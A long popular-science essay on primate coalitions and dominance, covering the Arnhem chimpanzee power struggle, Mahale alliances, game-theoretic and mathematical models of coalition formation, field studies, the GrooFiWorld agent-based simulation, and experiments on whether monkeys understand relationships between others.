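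Nikkie became alpha again with Yeroen as his ally, and Dandy took Luit's place as their common rival. Then in 1984 Yeroen joined Dandy against Nikkie, who tried to jump the moat and drowned. With Nikkie gone, Yeroen and Dandy became rivals. A year later the zoo showed the colony a film, and when a life-sized Nikkie appeared on the wall, Dandy ran screaming into Yeroen's lap.

### What de Waal saw and what he inferred

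Nobody saw either of the night fights, but de Waal infers from the injuries that Yeroen and Nikkie fought each other in July and attacked Luit together in September. Luit was stronger than Yeroen and at least as strong as Nikkie, so neither male alone could easily have hurt him so badly and come away almost unmarked. Blood on the floor, walls and wire roof suggests a long chase, rather than a surprise attack while Luit slept, as some veterinarians suggested.

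De Waal reports that before the July fight, Yeroen and Nikkie sat within two metres of each other in 53 per cent of samples taken every five minutes. While Luit was alpha, their time together and their support for each other in conflicts both fell significantly, which fits the claim that Luit rose because the alliance against him had weakened. Their time together peaked at 84 per cent after his death.

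Nikkie's drift towards Luit also shows up in the data. One of de Waal's students recorded which two of the three males displayed together in 1979. Luit and Nikkie were the pair in 14 per cent of the 111 joint displays when no female was in oestrus, and in 30 per cent of the 107 when at least one was.

The motives are much less certain. De Waal regards Yeroen's support for Nikkie as his side of a deal that gave him access to females, and he thinks Yeroen ended the alliance because Nikkie stopped allowing that access. The timing of the July attack fits this explanation, but it also fits a male who had come to expect help and lashed out when he didn't get it, with no notion of a bargain. The killing removed a rival to Yeroen and Nikkie, but de Waal writes that there is no way to know whether they intended this or attacked in blind frustration at their loss of status.

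Captivity clearly mattered, since a wild male in Luit's position might have kept away from the others. De Waal argues that the cages made the killing possible but don't explain it, because the males had slept in the same quarters on nearly 800 nights without fighting. Fieldworkers have since seen or inferred ten cases in which wild male chimpanzees together killed an adult male of their own community.

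### Changing sides at Mahale

Toshisada Nishida had watched a similar contest among wild chimpanzees in the Mahale Mountains of Tanzania, in a group of 27 with three adult males. The lowest-ranking male at first supported the alpha, then switched to the second-ranking male, who attacked the alpha and took his position. The old alpha had been the only male to mate, and he lost that privilege completely. Nishida called the third male's behaviour "allegiance fickleness" and suggested that it could favour the evolution of social intelligence. Unlike Yeroen, who kept one partner for the contest over rank and changed sides only over females, the Mahale male changed sides over rank itself.

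A later struggle in another Mahale community lasted longer. Hosaka (1995), in *A Rival Yesterday Is a Friend Today*, describes how Ntologi was alpha for nearly 12 years until Kalunde, the second-ranking male, and the younger Nsaba together drove him out in 1991. Ntologi wandered alone at first and later with one other outcast.

Kalunde now had two rivals, Nsaba and an energetic male named Shike. Nsaba was not much afraid of Kalunde but gave way to Shike, and Shike feared Kalunde. Kalunde could keep either rival in check by siding with the other. After Shike fell fatally ill, Nsaba began to challenge Kalunde persistently, and Kalunde could not find another coalition that worked. Within weeks the males had scattered. Ntologi reappeared in January 1992 and took back the alpha position.

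Kalunde was now third, below Ntologi and Nsaba, but Ntologi groomed with him often, gave him meat and would not let Nsaba groom him. Kalunde joined Ntologi in attacks on Nsaba. He also went off with Nsaba from time to time, and occasionally started an attack on Ntologi with Nsaba's help, then deserted Nsaba partway through and went back to grooming with Ntologi. Hosaka thinks Kalunde was showing Ntologi that he could change partners, but Kalunde may simply have been torn between two males who both attracted and frightened him. The arrangement kept Ntologi in power for more than three years, until he too had to pant-grunt to Nsaba.

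### Why a weaker male can be in demand

Suppose that three males have fighting strengths of 10, 7 and 5, and that partners' strengths add up. The strongest male beats either of the others alone, but any two males together beat the third, since even the two weakest have a combined strength of 12.

The Shapley-Shubik power index, which game theorists devised for voting bodies, measures how often a member turns a losing side into a winning one by joining it. The three males can join a coalition one at a time in six possible orders. No male can win alone but any two can win together, so the second male to join always turns the losing side into a winning one. Each male comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3. The strongest male's extra strength gives him no extra power. But if his strength were 13, he would outweigh the other two together, and his index would rise to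 1 while theirs fell to zero.

The sociologist Theodore Caplow's theory of triads offers a reason why the weakest male might do especially well, even though all three have an index of 1/3. Caplow assumes that each member wants to control as many of the others as possible, that a winning pair controls the one left out, and that the stronger partner controls the weaker. The male with strength 7 gains nothing by joining the male with strength 10, who would still control him, but if he joins the male with strength 5, he controls both of the others. The strongest male needs to prevent that by finding a partner, and only the weakest has a reason to join him. Both of the likely coalitions therefore include the weakest male.

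This fits Luit and Nikkie's daily competition for Yeroen's company, and Ntologi's attentions to Kalunde. De Waal describes Luit's downfall similarly, as a case of "strength is weakness," in which the strongest of three gives the other two a reason to combine because he would try to keep the gains for himself. The argument also explains why a rival's death can be bad for a male in the middle. Once Shike was gone, for example, Kalunde had nobody to play off against Nsaba.

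The potential ally with the best bargaining position can also be the strongest one. Ronald Noë, who studied coalitions among male baboons, described a "veto game" in which one male can win with either of two partners, but those two can't win without him. Suppose a male of strength 11 is guarding a female, and three others have strengths of 8, 5 and 4. The male with strength 8 can beat the guard with either partner, but the other two have a combined strength of only 9. Among the three, the male with strength 8 has a power index of 2/3, and each of the others has 1/6.

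The partners have something to bargain over because males can't share a fertilisation, as Watts (1998) points out in *Coalitionary mate guarding by male chimpanzees at Ngogo, Kibale National Park, Uganda*. Two baboons may together drive off a male guarding a female, but only one of them can father the infant. An irreplaceable partner can hold out for a larger share of the chances to mate.

All these calculations leave out a good deal. Two chimpanzees who fight badly together may be weaker than their combined strengths suggest, and at Arnhem the females' support also counted. A power index also doesn't imply that the animals understand the bargaining power it measures. A male might work out that two rivals both need him, or he might just respond to whoever is grooming him that day.

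### When is a coalition worth joining?

Primatologists classify coalitions by the ranks of those involved. In a conservative, or all-down, coalition, every partner outranks the target. In a revolutionary, or all-up, coalition, every partner ranks below the target. A bridging coalition has at least one partner above the target and at least one below. Yeroen and Nikkie's coalition was revolutionary when they attacked Luit's position, and largely conservative when they worked to keep him subordinate after Nikkie became alpha.

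A mathematical model by van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel (2004), in *A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males*, predicts when each type should occur. It assumes that males compete for a fixed number of fertilisations and that a male's share depends on his rank. In a group of *N* males, the share of the male at rank *d* is

*x*(*d*) = *b*(1 − *b*)^(*d* − 1) / (1 − (1 − *b*)^*N*)

Each male gets a fraction 1 − *b* of what the male just above him gets, and the denominator makes the shares add up to 1. The number *b* measures how steep the hierarchy is, from near 0, where all the males do about equally well, to near 1, where the alpha takes almost everything.

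A coalition has to be both profitable and feasible. It is profitable if each member's new share exceeds his old one by more than *C*, the cost of forming and maintaining the coalition, including the risk of injury. It is feasible if the members' combined strength, after costs, is greater than the target's. Fighting strength is hard to measure, so van Schaik and colleagues use each male's share of fertilisations as a proxy.

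Suppose that in a group of three males, those at ranks 2 and 3 want to overthrow the alpha and move up one place each, and that each partner loses 3 percentage points by joining the coalition. The numbers below follow from the formula.

| Steepness (*b*) | Shares at ranks 1, 2 and 3 | Ranks 2 and 3 combined, after costs | Gain to the rank 3 male, before costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35%, 33%, 32% | 59% | 1.7 points | Feasible but not profitable |
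| 0.3 | 46%, 32%, 22% | 48% | 9.6 points | Feasible and profitable |
| 0.6 | 64%, 26%, 10% | 30% | 15.4 points | Profitable but not feasible |

Revolutionary coalitions, which change ranks, should therefore be most common in hierarchies of intermediate steepness. Lower-ranking males have the most to gain in a steep hierarchy but can't beat the alpha, while in a flat one they can beat him easily but gain little by taking his position. In flat hierarchies the model instead predicts levelling coalitions, in which middle- or low-ranking males take a fertile female from a high-ranking male without changing the ranks. Many known coalitions among savanna baboons are of this type, and their members are mostly males past their prime.

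Bridging coalitions are always feasible, because one partner could beat the target without help. That partner gains no rank, so he needs another reason to take part, most obviously to help a relative. In a coalition of two, he benefits indirectly if the relative's gain, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds what he loses by taking part. In the steepest hierarchy in the table, an alpha who lifts a full brother (relatedness 0.5) from rank 3 to rank 2 gets an indirect benefit of 7.7 points and loses 3, while in the flattest the benefit is less than one point. Bridging coalitions that change ranks should therefore be most common where the hierarchy is steep and males live with close relatives.

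In the model, partners in a conservative coalition already outrank their target, so beating it can't improve their ranks. Van Schaik and colleagues expect such coalitions to form mainly as a defence against revolutionary ones.

Under the model, revolutionary coalitions should also be small, with two or three members who rank just below the target, and should form mostly to take the top position. If two males tried to rise past several others at once, everyone they passed would have a reason to help the target get his place back. The Arnhem and Mahale takeovers fit this description well, but they are only a few famous cases. The model works equally well whether males weigh the odds or merely inherit or learn habits that tend to succeed.

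### Coalitions and rank in wild macaques

Researchers need to follow many coalitions, including minor ones, to find out whether they change rank outside a few dramatic cases. In *Temporal dynamics and fitness consequences of coalition formation in male primates*, Neumann, Kulik and colleagues (2022) recorded 128 coalitions involving 28 males over about two years, in two groups of wild crested macaques on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. Of these coalitions, 88 (69 per cent) were conservative, 24 (19 per cent) bridging and 16 (13 per cent) revolutionary.

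The team gave each male an Elo rating, a score that rises with each win and falls with each loss, and recalculated it every ten days for 120 days after each coalition. Males who had taken part in a coalition later had higher ratings than expected, and targets had lower ones. The gap was largest between 10 and 30 days afterwards and then faded. Revolutionary coalitions had the biggest effect, as expected from the model, even though they were the rarest type observed. The team saw no levelling coalitions.

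One result fits the model less well. Partners in revolutionary coalitions gained most when their combined strength was low compared with the target's, when the attack should have been hardest to win. But Neumann and colleagues counted an attack as a coalition only if the target left or fled. Their sample therefore leaves out failed attacks, and the males who succeed against the odds may already be stronger than their ratings suggest.

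The main result has the same problem. The analysis controlled for each male's current rating, age and rate of aggression, but a male who is growing stronger may both join coalitions and win more fights afterwards, without one causing the other. The results for revolutionary coalitions are based on just 16 events, though the fall in the targets' ratings is still hard to attribute to chance.

Conservative coalitions were associated with smaller changes in rank, but Neumann and colleagues doubt that they are as unprofitable as assumed in the model. An aging male who would otherwise fall in the hierarchy may keep his rank by joining them, and repeated attacks may discourage lower-ranking males from mounting a challenge. Genetic tests on 19 infants showed that males with higher dominance ratings around the time of conception were more likely to be the father.

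### Females against males

The model covers males competing for a fixed number of fertilisations, so it is of little use for explaining coalitions of females. In bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, these may matter more than coalitions of males. Male bonobos are larger than females, yet females often outrank them. In *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compiled observations from six wild communities, totalling 30 community-years (a community-year is one community watched for one year). Males gave way to females in 61 per cent of 1,786 conflicts between the sexes. The figure ranged from 18 per cent in one community-year to 100 per cent in another.

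Surbeck and colleagues compared three explanations for this variation. The first is that winning makes an animal more likely to win again, and losing makes it more likely to lose again. A computer simulation of this effect predicts that females will do better in groups with more males, because males who keep losing to one another end up below some females. The second is that males have less reason to be aggressive when several females show signs of fertility at once and no male can monopolise them. The third is that females gain power by attacking males together. The frequency of female coalitions made a detectable difference, but the proportion of males and the overlap in the females' fertility signals did not.

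The researchers had detailed coalition records for five of the communities, covering 15 community-years. Females directed 85 per cent of their coalitions against males. In communities and years with more female coalitions, females won more of their conflicts with males and outranked a larger share of the males.

The evidence for the link is suggestive but not decisive. For conflicts won, the evidence was very strong under one way of allowing for differences between communities (p < 0.001) but just missed the usual threshold under another (p = 0.059). For rank, the corresponding p-values were 0.036 and 0.083, and the full models did not predict rank significantly better than models without the two explanations being tested. Counting only coalitions against males gave broadly similar results. Causation could also run the other way, if females who already dominate males are more willing to attack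 them.

Female coalitions were rare as well. Even in the community where they were most frequent, observers saw one every 11 days on average, and in another about one every 200 days. If coalitions do keep males in check, a few attacks must affect how males behave in many later encounters. A male could learn to change his behavior from a beating without thinking about alliances.

Female chimpanzees in the wild seldom form coalitions and rank below all the adult males. They often forage alone because food is scarce and they have infants to carry. Bryer, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Female Affiliation and Status in Semi‐Free‐Ranging Chimpanzees*, studied 17 males and 28 females at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, where staff give every animal enough to eat and the females are on birth control. Those pressures were mostly gone, and the females spent as much time near others and grooming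 as the males did.

Among chimpanzees seen attacking others, a female made on average 22.9 per cent of her attacks in coalitions, and a male 6.5 per cent. Over two years, observers recorded 59 coalitions among adults: 21 of females only, 16 of males only and 22 of both. In 45 of them, the partners were protecting or supporting the victim of an earlier attack, so most were not obviously bids for rank.

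Nine females outranked at least one of the three lowest-ranking males, but their position was still far from that of female bonobos. Males won 380 aggressive encounters with females and lost 14, and no male ever pant-grunted to a female. The comparison with wild chimpanzees also relies on other studies, and most of the Ngamba chimpanzees were orphans. Still, these females belong to the same species as wild females, who hardly ever form coalitions, so the difference in their behaviour probably comes from food, infants and company rather than from what they can understand. The same could be true of some differences between species.

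### From allies to offspring

Coalitions matter to evolution only if they affect how many offspring an animal leaves. Feldblum, Krupenye and colleagues (2021), in *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees*, looked for this link at Gombe in Tanzania, using 56 conceptions between 1980 and 2014 with genetically identified fathers. They counted each male's strong ties, meaning the males he spent more time with in small groups than the community average that year. Males with one standard deviation more strong ties had 63 per cent higher odds of fathering a given infant, after adjusting for age, rank and relatedness to the mother.

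Forty-five of the fathers were not alphas. Lower-ranking males were more likely to father offspring if they had many strong ties or a close bond with the alpha. A close bond with the second-ranking male did not help. Alphas probably let their friends mate, since earlier studies found that they did this for males who groomed or supported them.

Rank helped males father infants mainly at the top. Alphas fathered 20 per cent of the infants, while each rank from second to tenth accounted for roughly 7 to 10 per cent. Once Feldblum and colleagues left the alphas out, rank no longer predicted fatherhood directly. This pattern doesn't fit the smooth decline in van Schaik and colleagues' model well, but it gives males even more reason to fight mainly over the top position. Twelve of the 36 males who reached the age of 16 became alpha at some point.

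Males who spent more time together in small groups were also more likely to form coalitions. The researchers did not test the full sequence from friendship through coalitions to offspring in a single analysis, so the evidence for each step is a separate correlation. Popular males might also have been healthier or more skilful, and would have had offspring anyway for that reason.

Males with many strong ties tended to have coalition partners who did not form coalitions with each other. In earlier work at Gombe, males in this in-between position were more likely to rise in rank and father offspring. The position resembles Yeroen's between Luit and Nikkie, and could give a male similar leverage.

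A male might seek a position between two rivals because he knows they are rivals. Feldblum and colleagues mention research suggesting that chimpanzees can understand social leverage, but prefer a simpler explanation for the pattern at Gombe. A male who forms as many strong bonds as he can will end up between some pairs of rivals whether or not he knows they are rivals. Kalunde may have known that Ntologi and Nsaba were rivals, since he attacked Ntologi with Nsaba's help and then went straight back to Ntologi. But he could have done this by watching only how each male behaved towards him, and it takes experiments to tell whether primates also keep track of the relationships between others.

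## Can coalition politics arise without strategic understanding?

Animals might form coalitions, and those coalitions might show patterns, even if the animals knew nothing about relationships between others. We need to know which patterns would appear without that knowledge to judge what a real coalition implies about the minds behind it. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez (2012), in *An Individual-Oriented Model on the Emergence of Support in Fights, Its Reciprocation*, investigated this with a computer simulation called GrooFiWorld. Its simulated monkeys can't recruit allies or remember favours, and they know nothing about relationships between others.

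### The rules of GrooFiWorld

GrooFiWorld grew out of DomWorld, an earlier simulation in which individuals only moved and fought. *Emergent Patterns of Social Affiliation in Primates, a Model* (Puga-Gonzalez, Hildenbrandt and Hemelrijk, 2009) added grooming and used 12 simulated individuals, called agents. The 2012 version has 30. Each agent has a position on an open plane, a dominance value that measures its ability to win fights, and a level of anxiety. The model has no food, mating or kinship.

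When an agent's turn comes, it does the following:

1. It checks whether another agent is within 8 units. If not, it looks further away and rejoins the others if it has strayed, which keeps the group together.
2. If another agent is that close, it estimates whether it would win a fight.
3. If it expects to win, it attacks. The loser runs off and the winner follows for a short distance. The winner's dominance value rises and the loser's falls.
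4. If it expects to lose, it may groom the other agent instead, and the more anxious it is, the more likely it is to do so. Grooming calms both of them. Anxiety rises after a fight and during periods without grooming.

Agents take turns in random order, except that those within 10 units of a fight get their next turn sooner. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez call this social facilitation.

The estimate in the second step takes very little thought. If two agents have dominance values *D*₁ and *D*₂, the first one's chance of winning is

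*p* = *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂)

The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent "expects" to win if the number is below *p*. A second, similar draw decides the real fight. The agent's dominance value then changes by (*w* − *p*) × *s*, where *w* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *s* is the intensity of aggression. Its opponent's value changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

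Suppose two females have dominance values of 20 and 10, so the stronger has a 2/3 chance of winning a fight. When aggression is intense, agents attack only after winning about two imaginary fights in a row. The stronger female therefore attacks in about 4/9 of her encounters with the weaker one, who attacks in about 1/9. For females at high aggression, *s* is 0.8, so a win by the stronger female changes each dominance value by about 0.27, and a win by the weaker one changes each by about 0.53.

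At low aggression, *s* is only 0.08, and the hierarchy stays much flatter. The two settings stand for two types of macaque society. In despotic species, such as rhesus and Japanese macaques, the hierarchy is steep and low-ranking animals seldom fight back. In egalitarian species, such as Tonkean and crested macaques, fights are milder and often go both ways.

None of these rules involves coalitions. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez count a coalition whenever two agents attack the same target in successive turns. If A attacks B and then C attacks B, they record C as supporting A against B. They say fieldworkers score real fights the same way.

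### Politics without politicians

The researchers ran the simulation ten times at each setting and analysed the females, because fieldworkers have studied coalitions in females more than in males. They also surveyed published studies of real primates for comparison.

| Pattern among females | Simulation, high aggression | Simulation, low aggression | Real primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights that involve a coalition | 10% | 7% | 5% (9% with vocal support) |
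| Conservative coalitions | 71% | 29% | 70% |
| Bridging coalitions | 21% | 27% | 26% |
| Revolutionary coalitions | 8% | 44% | 4% |
| Coalitions involving three individuals, including the target | 96% | 98% | 75% |
| Coalitions involving four individuals | 4% | 2% | 25% |
| Supporter outranks both the others | 67% | 24% | 84% |
| Supporter has a better relationship with the one it helps than with the target | 70% | 54% | 67% |

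At high aggression, the program produces a mix of coalition types close to the real one. The researchers had adjusted the program to match real grouping, dominance and grooming, but built it before they looked at data on coalitions, so they did not tune it to produce this result. However, the real percentages for the three types come from a single study of 18 female Japanese macaques, so the close match could partly be luck.

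The last two rows are the most relevant to what primates understand. A monkey that gets help from an individual that outranks its opponent may have compared the two and picked a helper strong enough to win. If the helper is also on better terms with the monkey than with the opponent, the monkey may have considered the relationship between the helper and the opponent too. Primatologists have read both patterns as signs of triadic awareness.

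The simulated monkeys show both patterns at high aggression without comparing anyone. An agent attacks only when it expects to win, so an agent that joins in usually outranks the target. It also has more chances to help the agents it grooms, because they are often near it.

The simulation also produces what looks like an exchange of favours. Simulated females more often support those who support them, with a correlation of 0.38 at high aggression and 0.27 at low aggression (0 would mean no association). They also support those who groom them and groom those who support them. Real females reciprocated support in five of the ten tests in the survey.

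Some of this reciprocity arises when a victim fleeing one attacker happens to enter another agent's personal space. The second agent attacks the victim and drives it back towards the first, and the two attackers then take turns "supporting" each other. These cases account for 25 per cent of support at high aggression and 7 per cent at low aggression. Excluding them weakens the reciprocity but does not eliminate it.

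Simulated females more often oppose the same individuals that they more often support. An animal that sorted its companions into allies and adversaries should oppose the ones it often supports less often. Joan Silk expected this pattern in male bonnet macaques, but she found that they too more often supported the males they more often opposed. Animals that are frequently near each other's fights have more opportunities to do both, which would explain her result without any sorting.

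### Taking the simulation apart

In a simulation, researchers can remove one cause and leave the rest alone. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez removed the effect of proximity by having agents interact with randomly chosen partners, and the effect of rank by shuffling dominance values among agents after every turn.

With random partners, the share of fights at high aggression that involved a coalition fell from 10 to 2 per cent, and the correlation for reciprocal support fell from 0.38 to 0.02. With shuffled ranks, coalitions were nearly as common as before, but the three types became equally frequent and supporters no longer tended to outrank the others. With both changes together, 94 per cent of the significant coalition patterns disappeared.

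The patterns of exchange were much less sensitive to the details of the rules. They persisted when agents considered grooming before fighting, when anxiety had no effect on grooming, and when agents attacked at a fixed rate whatever their chance of winning. They depend mainly on some individuals being near each other more often than others.

This creates a problem for a common method in field studies. Animals that are often close together may help each other simply because they are near, so researchers use partial correlation to remove the influence of proximity and rank. If help given still correlates with help received, they conclude that the animals keep track of favours. In GrooFiWorld the correlation also remained after this correction, although the agents keep no records. The correction assumes that influences are linear and additive, but a fight changes where everybody stands, and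 so who fights next, in a more complex way.

### Where the simulation goes wrong

At low aggression, 44 per cent of coalitions are revolutionary. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez attribute this to the males. In the flatter hierarchy no female outranks a male, and the group contains nine males rather than six, so females have more chances to attack someone who ranks above them. Without the attacks on males, revolutionary coalitions are again the rarest type.

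Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez had no data on coalition types from females of egalitarian species, so the high figure was a prediction. Neumann and colleagues later found few revolutionary coalitions in crested macaques, an egalitarian species, but they studied males, so the prediction about females remains open. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez listed 21 predictions about females. They found published evidence for four, against two, and none on the other 15.

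The simulation also produces too few coalitions with four participants, 2 to 4 per cent instead of 25. The researchers suggest that adding sex might help, since males would then gather around fertile females and more males would be near any fight.

A more serious gap is that agents in GrooFiWorld never recruit help. A capuchin in trouble can do so by jerking its head towards a particular individual and then back towards its opponent, a signal primatologists call a headflag. The simulation can reproduce who helps whom, but not the choice of whom to ask.

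Agents also gain little from being helped, because the program treats every fight as a contest between two agents. When C attacks B after A has done so, C's strength does not add to A's, and B is only slightly weaker from losing the first fight. The simulated revolutionary coalition is therefore two separate attacks on a superior by agents that each happened to expect a win, whereas in the coalitions at Arnhem and Mahale, males who could not have won alone won together.

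### Testing the hierarchy against macaques

GrooFiWorld takes its rules for winning and losing from DomWorld, so any faults in DomWorld may affect GrooFiWorld too. Bryson, Ando and Lehmann (2011), in *Agent-based models as scientific methodology*, rebuilt DomWorld from its published descriptions, obtained the same results, and checked them against what primatologists know about macaques.

Low-ranking agents in the model win far too often compared with real macaques. In the version tested, females start with an average dominance value of about 8 and males with about 16, so an average female beats an average male in one fight out of three. Real macaques hardly ever defeat an animal far above them, especially in despotic species. Adult ranks also change very rarely, and when they do, it is mostly because animals mature, age or join the group. A rising macaque usually works its way up by challenging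 those just above it.

In the DomWorld simulation, upsets, in which a lower-ranked animal beats a higher-ranked one, drive changes in the hierarchy. At high aggression, each upset changes dominance values a lot, so ranks keep shifting and would end up in random order if the program ran for long enough. Bryson and colleagues argue that this undermines one of DomWorld's best-known results, that females come to outrank males. The females start at the bottom, so a drift towards random order looks like a rise, but on average it could never put more than half of them above the males.

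This criticism applies less to GrooFiWorld because its agents are more cautious. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez report that one agent in a pair now beats the other about as consistently as in data from two despotic macaque species.

Both simulations also place dominant agents at the centre of the group and subordinates at the edge. This result has held up better. When Bryson and colleagues kept every rank fixed, dominant agents still ended up in the centre, provided they moved towards the places subordinates had just left. Real macaques often do this without a fight, when a dominant animal walks up and the subordinate moves away.

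*Better Safe than Sorry* (Evers, de Vries and colleagues, 2011) also used a fixed hierarchy and made serious fights between animals of very different rank rare. Dominants again ended up in the centre in most conditions. But when agents fled after losing and did not otherwise avoid others, each met all the others about equally often. They met those of similar rank more often only when they also kept away from likely attackers. GrooFiWorld's explanation of reciprocity requires some pairs to meet more often than others, and this comparison suggests that having dominants in the centre does not guarantee that. However, agents move differently in the two programs, and Evers and colleagues were studying positions and encounters, not coalitions.

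### Whom does a monkey ask for help?

Recruitment is a better test of triadic awareness than records of who helped whom, because the animal in trouble chooses which ally to seek. Silk found that male bonnet macaques consistently chose allies who outranked both themselves and their opponents. Friederike Range and Ronald Noë found much the same in juvenile sooty mangabeys, but pointed out that a monkey could do this by recruiting anyone who ranks above itself.

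Suppose the monkey ranked fourth in its group is fighting the one ranked fifth. Everyone above the fourth monkey also outranks its opponent, so Range and Noë's rule always gives a suitable ally. If the fourth monkey is fighting the second, the rule can fail, because it allows the third monkey as an ally. A monkey that always asks the highest-ranking individual present will avoid this mistake, because if anyone present outranks the opponent, that individual does. Choices based on rank can therefore look well informed even if the monkey never compares its ally's rank with its opponent's.

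Perry, Barrett and Manson (2004), in *White-faced capuchin monkeys show triadic awareness in their choice of allies*, tested such rules on 110 fights among wild capuchins. The monkeys preferred allies who outranked their opponents, but either of the simple rules could explain this. They also preferred allies who got on better with them than with the opponent. The study measured how well two animals got on by how often they had been friendly or cooperative rather than hostile.

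A monkey could produce this second pattern by asking its best friend among those nearby for help. A monkey following that rule would still ask its best friend when that friend is even closer to the opponent, whereas a monkey with triadic awareness should ask somebody else. Perry and colleagues found that the capuchins did not preferentially ask their best friend, and concluded that the monkeys seemed to take the ally's relationship with the opponent into account.

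The evidence comes from one group of 21 monkeys in Costa Rica, and the original method had a weakness. Perry and colleagues compared each rule with random choice, and several rules can beat random choice at once. Kajokaite, Whalen and colleagues (2019), in *White-faced capuchin monkeys use both rank and relationship quality to recruit allies*, reanalysed the same fights, with Perry as one of the team, in a way that set rules against each other. They gave every bystander a score

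*S* = *aR* + *bQ* + *cRQ*

where *R* is the bystander's rank and *Q* is the quality of its relationship with the monkey asking for help. The data determine the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. The chance of being asked depends on how a bystander's score compares with those of the others present, so a middle-ranking monkey is an attractive ally in weak company and an unattractive one next to the alpha.

The capuchins relied mainly on rank, but relationship quality also mattered, particularly when the potential ally ranked low. They combined two kinds of information, which is more than Range and Noë's rule requires. But the formula doesn't include the ally's relationship with the opponent. A monkey could follow it by knowing who is powerful and who is friendly to itself, so the reanalysis makes the case for triadic awareness less clear than it was in 2004.

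Distance could matter here too, because the researchers treated monkeys within 10 to 20 metres as available, and a fighting monkey may find it easier to signal to one 3 metres away than to one 15 metres away. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez suspect that the animals nearest a fight tend to be high-ranking because they risk the least there.

Kajokaite and colleagues also describe a study of captive Japanese macaques by Gabriele Schino's team. When choosing allies, the macaques preferred animals that outranked their opponent but avoided the opponent's relatives, which requires knowing who those relatives are. However, the method could not show that this combined rule explained the choices better than a simpler one.

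### Listening to other animals' quarrels

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by testing an animal that is not involved in the fight. Female baboons inherit their family's rank and are also ranked within the family. In *Hierarchical classification by rank and kinship in baboons*, Bergman, Beehner and colleagues (2003) played sequences of recorded calls to wild baboons in Botswana, some of which sounded as if a lower-ranking animal had defeated a higher-ranking one. The listeners responded more strongly when the two came from different families than when they came from the same one.

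According to The Penn Gazette's *Who's Who on the Savannah*, a rank reversal between two sisters affects ranks only within their family, while a reversal between members of different families can make the two families swap ranks. The baboons therefore had good reason to pay more attention to the second kind. To tell the two kinds apart, a listener must recognise the callers, know which normally outranks the other and know whether they are related.

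The quarrel came from a loudspeaker, so where the animals usually stand can't explain this result. A rule about asking for help can't explain it either, because the listener had no help to ask for. The baboons may have learned by association which voices go together and which animal usually gives way, but that would still be knowledge of the relationship between two others. This is the strongest evidence here that monkeys have triadic awareness. It does not establish that they use this awareness to choose allies or improve their rank, because paying attention to a surprising quarrel is only a first step towards exploiting it.

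### Do primates keep accounts?

Triadic awareness concerns the choice of an ally, but a lasting alliance also depends on what the partners do for each other over time. Primatologists have proposed several explanations of how animals match the help they give to the help they get. The most cognitively demanding is calculated reciprocity, in which an animal keeps count of what it has given to and received from each partner and adjusts its behaviour to the balance.

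Emotional bookkeeping requires less cognition. When a partner grooms or supports an animal, the animal comes to like that partner more, and it helps those it likes. It doesn't need to remember each favour because its liking for the partner reflects the favours it has received. This also explains how animals can trade grooming for support without knowing how much one is worth in terms of the other.

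A third explanation is symmetry-based reciprocity, in which two animals help each other equally because they share something that makes both helpful, such as being related or spending much of their time together. GrooFiWorld is an example, since proximity is mutual and its agents don't keep track of help given and received or form attachments.

Puga-Gonzalez and Sueur (2017), in *Friendships and Social Networks in an Individual-Based Model of Primate Social Behaviour*, asked whether attachments could replace spatial position in the simulation. They removed positions and had agents choose partners according to how much the two had groomed before, regardless of who had groomed whom. An agent could therefore favour a partner that never returned its grooming. This rule resembles emotional bookkeeping but is simpler, because past grooming produces a preference without a sense of being owed.

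Agents in this version reciprocated grooming and support. With 30 agents, the correlation for support was 0.15, compared with 0.38 and 0.27 in GrooFiWorld. But other patterns were lost: at high aggression, fights went both ways within pairs, unlike in despotic macaques, and at low aggression, most of the exchange between grooming and support disappeared. Puga-Gonzalez and Sueur concluded that space may matter more than friendship for the overall structure of macaque groups. Their simulation also confirms that observing reciprocity is little help in identifying its cause, since two quite different sets of rules produce it. Kajokaite found in her dissertation that capuchins reciprocate both grooming and coalition support, which fits all three explanations.

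When Hemelrijk and a colleague analysed the Arnhem chimpanzee data year by year, and when they looked at each sex separately, they did not find that the chimpanzees reciprocated opposition by siding against those who had sided against them. An earlier analysis had combined the same data across five summers and found that the chimpanzees reciprocated both opposition and support, while macaques reciprocated only support. Researchers had taken this as a sign that chimpanzees consider more aspects of a relationship and take revenge.

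Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez think the steepness of the hierarchy can explain whether animals reciprocate opposition. In a steep hierarchy, retaliating against a superior is dangerous, so opposition goes mostly from superiors to subordinates. In a flat one, the risks are similar for both sides and opposition becomes mutual. Two species could therefore differ in "revenge" without differing in intelligence.

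Calculated reciprocity and emotional bookkeeping predict different responses when a partner fails once to return a favour. An animal that keeps a running count should soon give that partner less help. An animal that goes by its feelings should keep helping a long-standing friend, unless the refusal makes it angry. Since anger is possible, Yeroen's attack on Nikkie fits either explanation.

### From "could" to "do"

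In GrooFiWorld, agents produce a realistic mix of coalition types, and a match between support given and received, without triadic awareness or a memory for favours. Neither pattern therefore requires these abilities, even if real macaques turn out to be much cleverer than the agents.

But the counterexample covers only the behavior GrooFiWorld produces, which doesn't include a male recruiting a partner to overthrow a superior or keeping two rivals apart for months. Those behaviors may require strategic understanding, or another simple mechanism may be enough, but we can't tell which from the simulation.

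Showing that simple rules could produce a pattern also does not establish that primates rely on those rules. Different causes can produce the same behaviour, and the playback experiment indicates that baboons have knowledge that the simulated agents lack. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez say they do not mean to show that primates are unintelligent. They suggest that for some species the simulation may describe coalitions as they are now, and for others as they were before the animals evolved more sophisticated ways of choosing sides. The same question arises for spotted hyenas, whose coalitions resemble those of primates in several respects.

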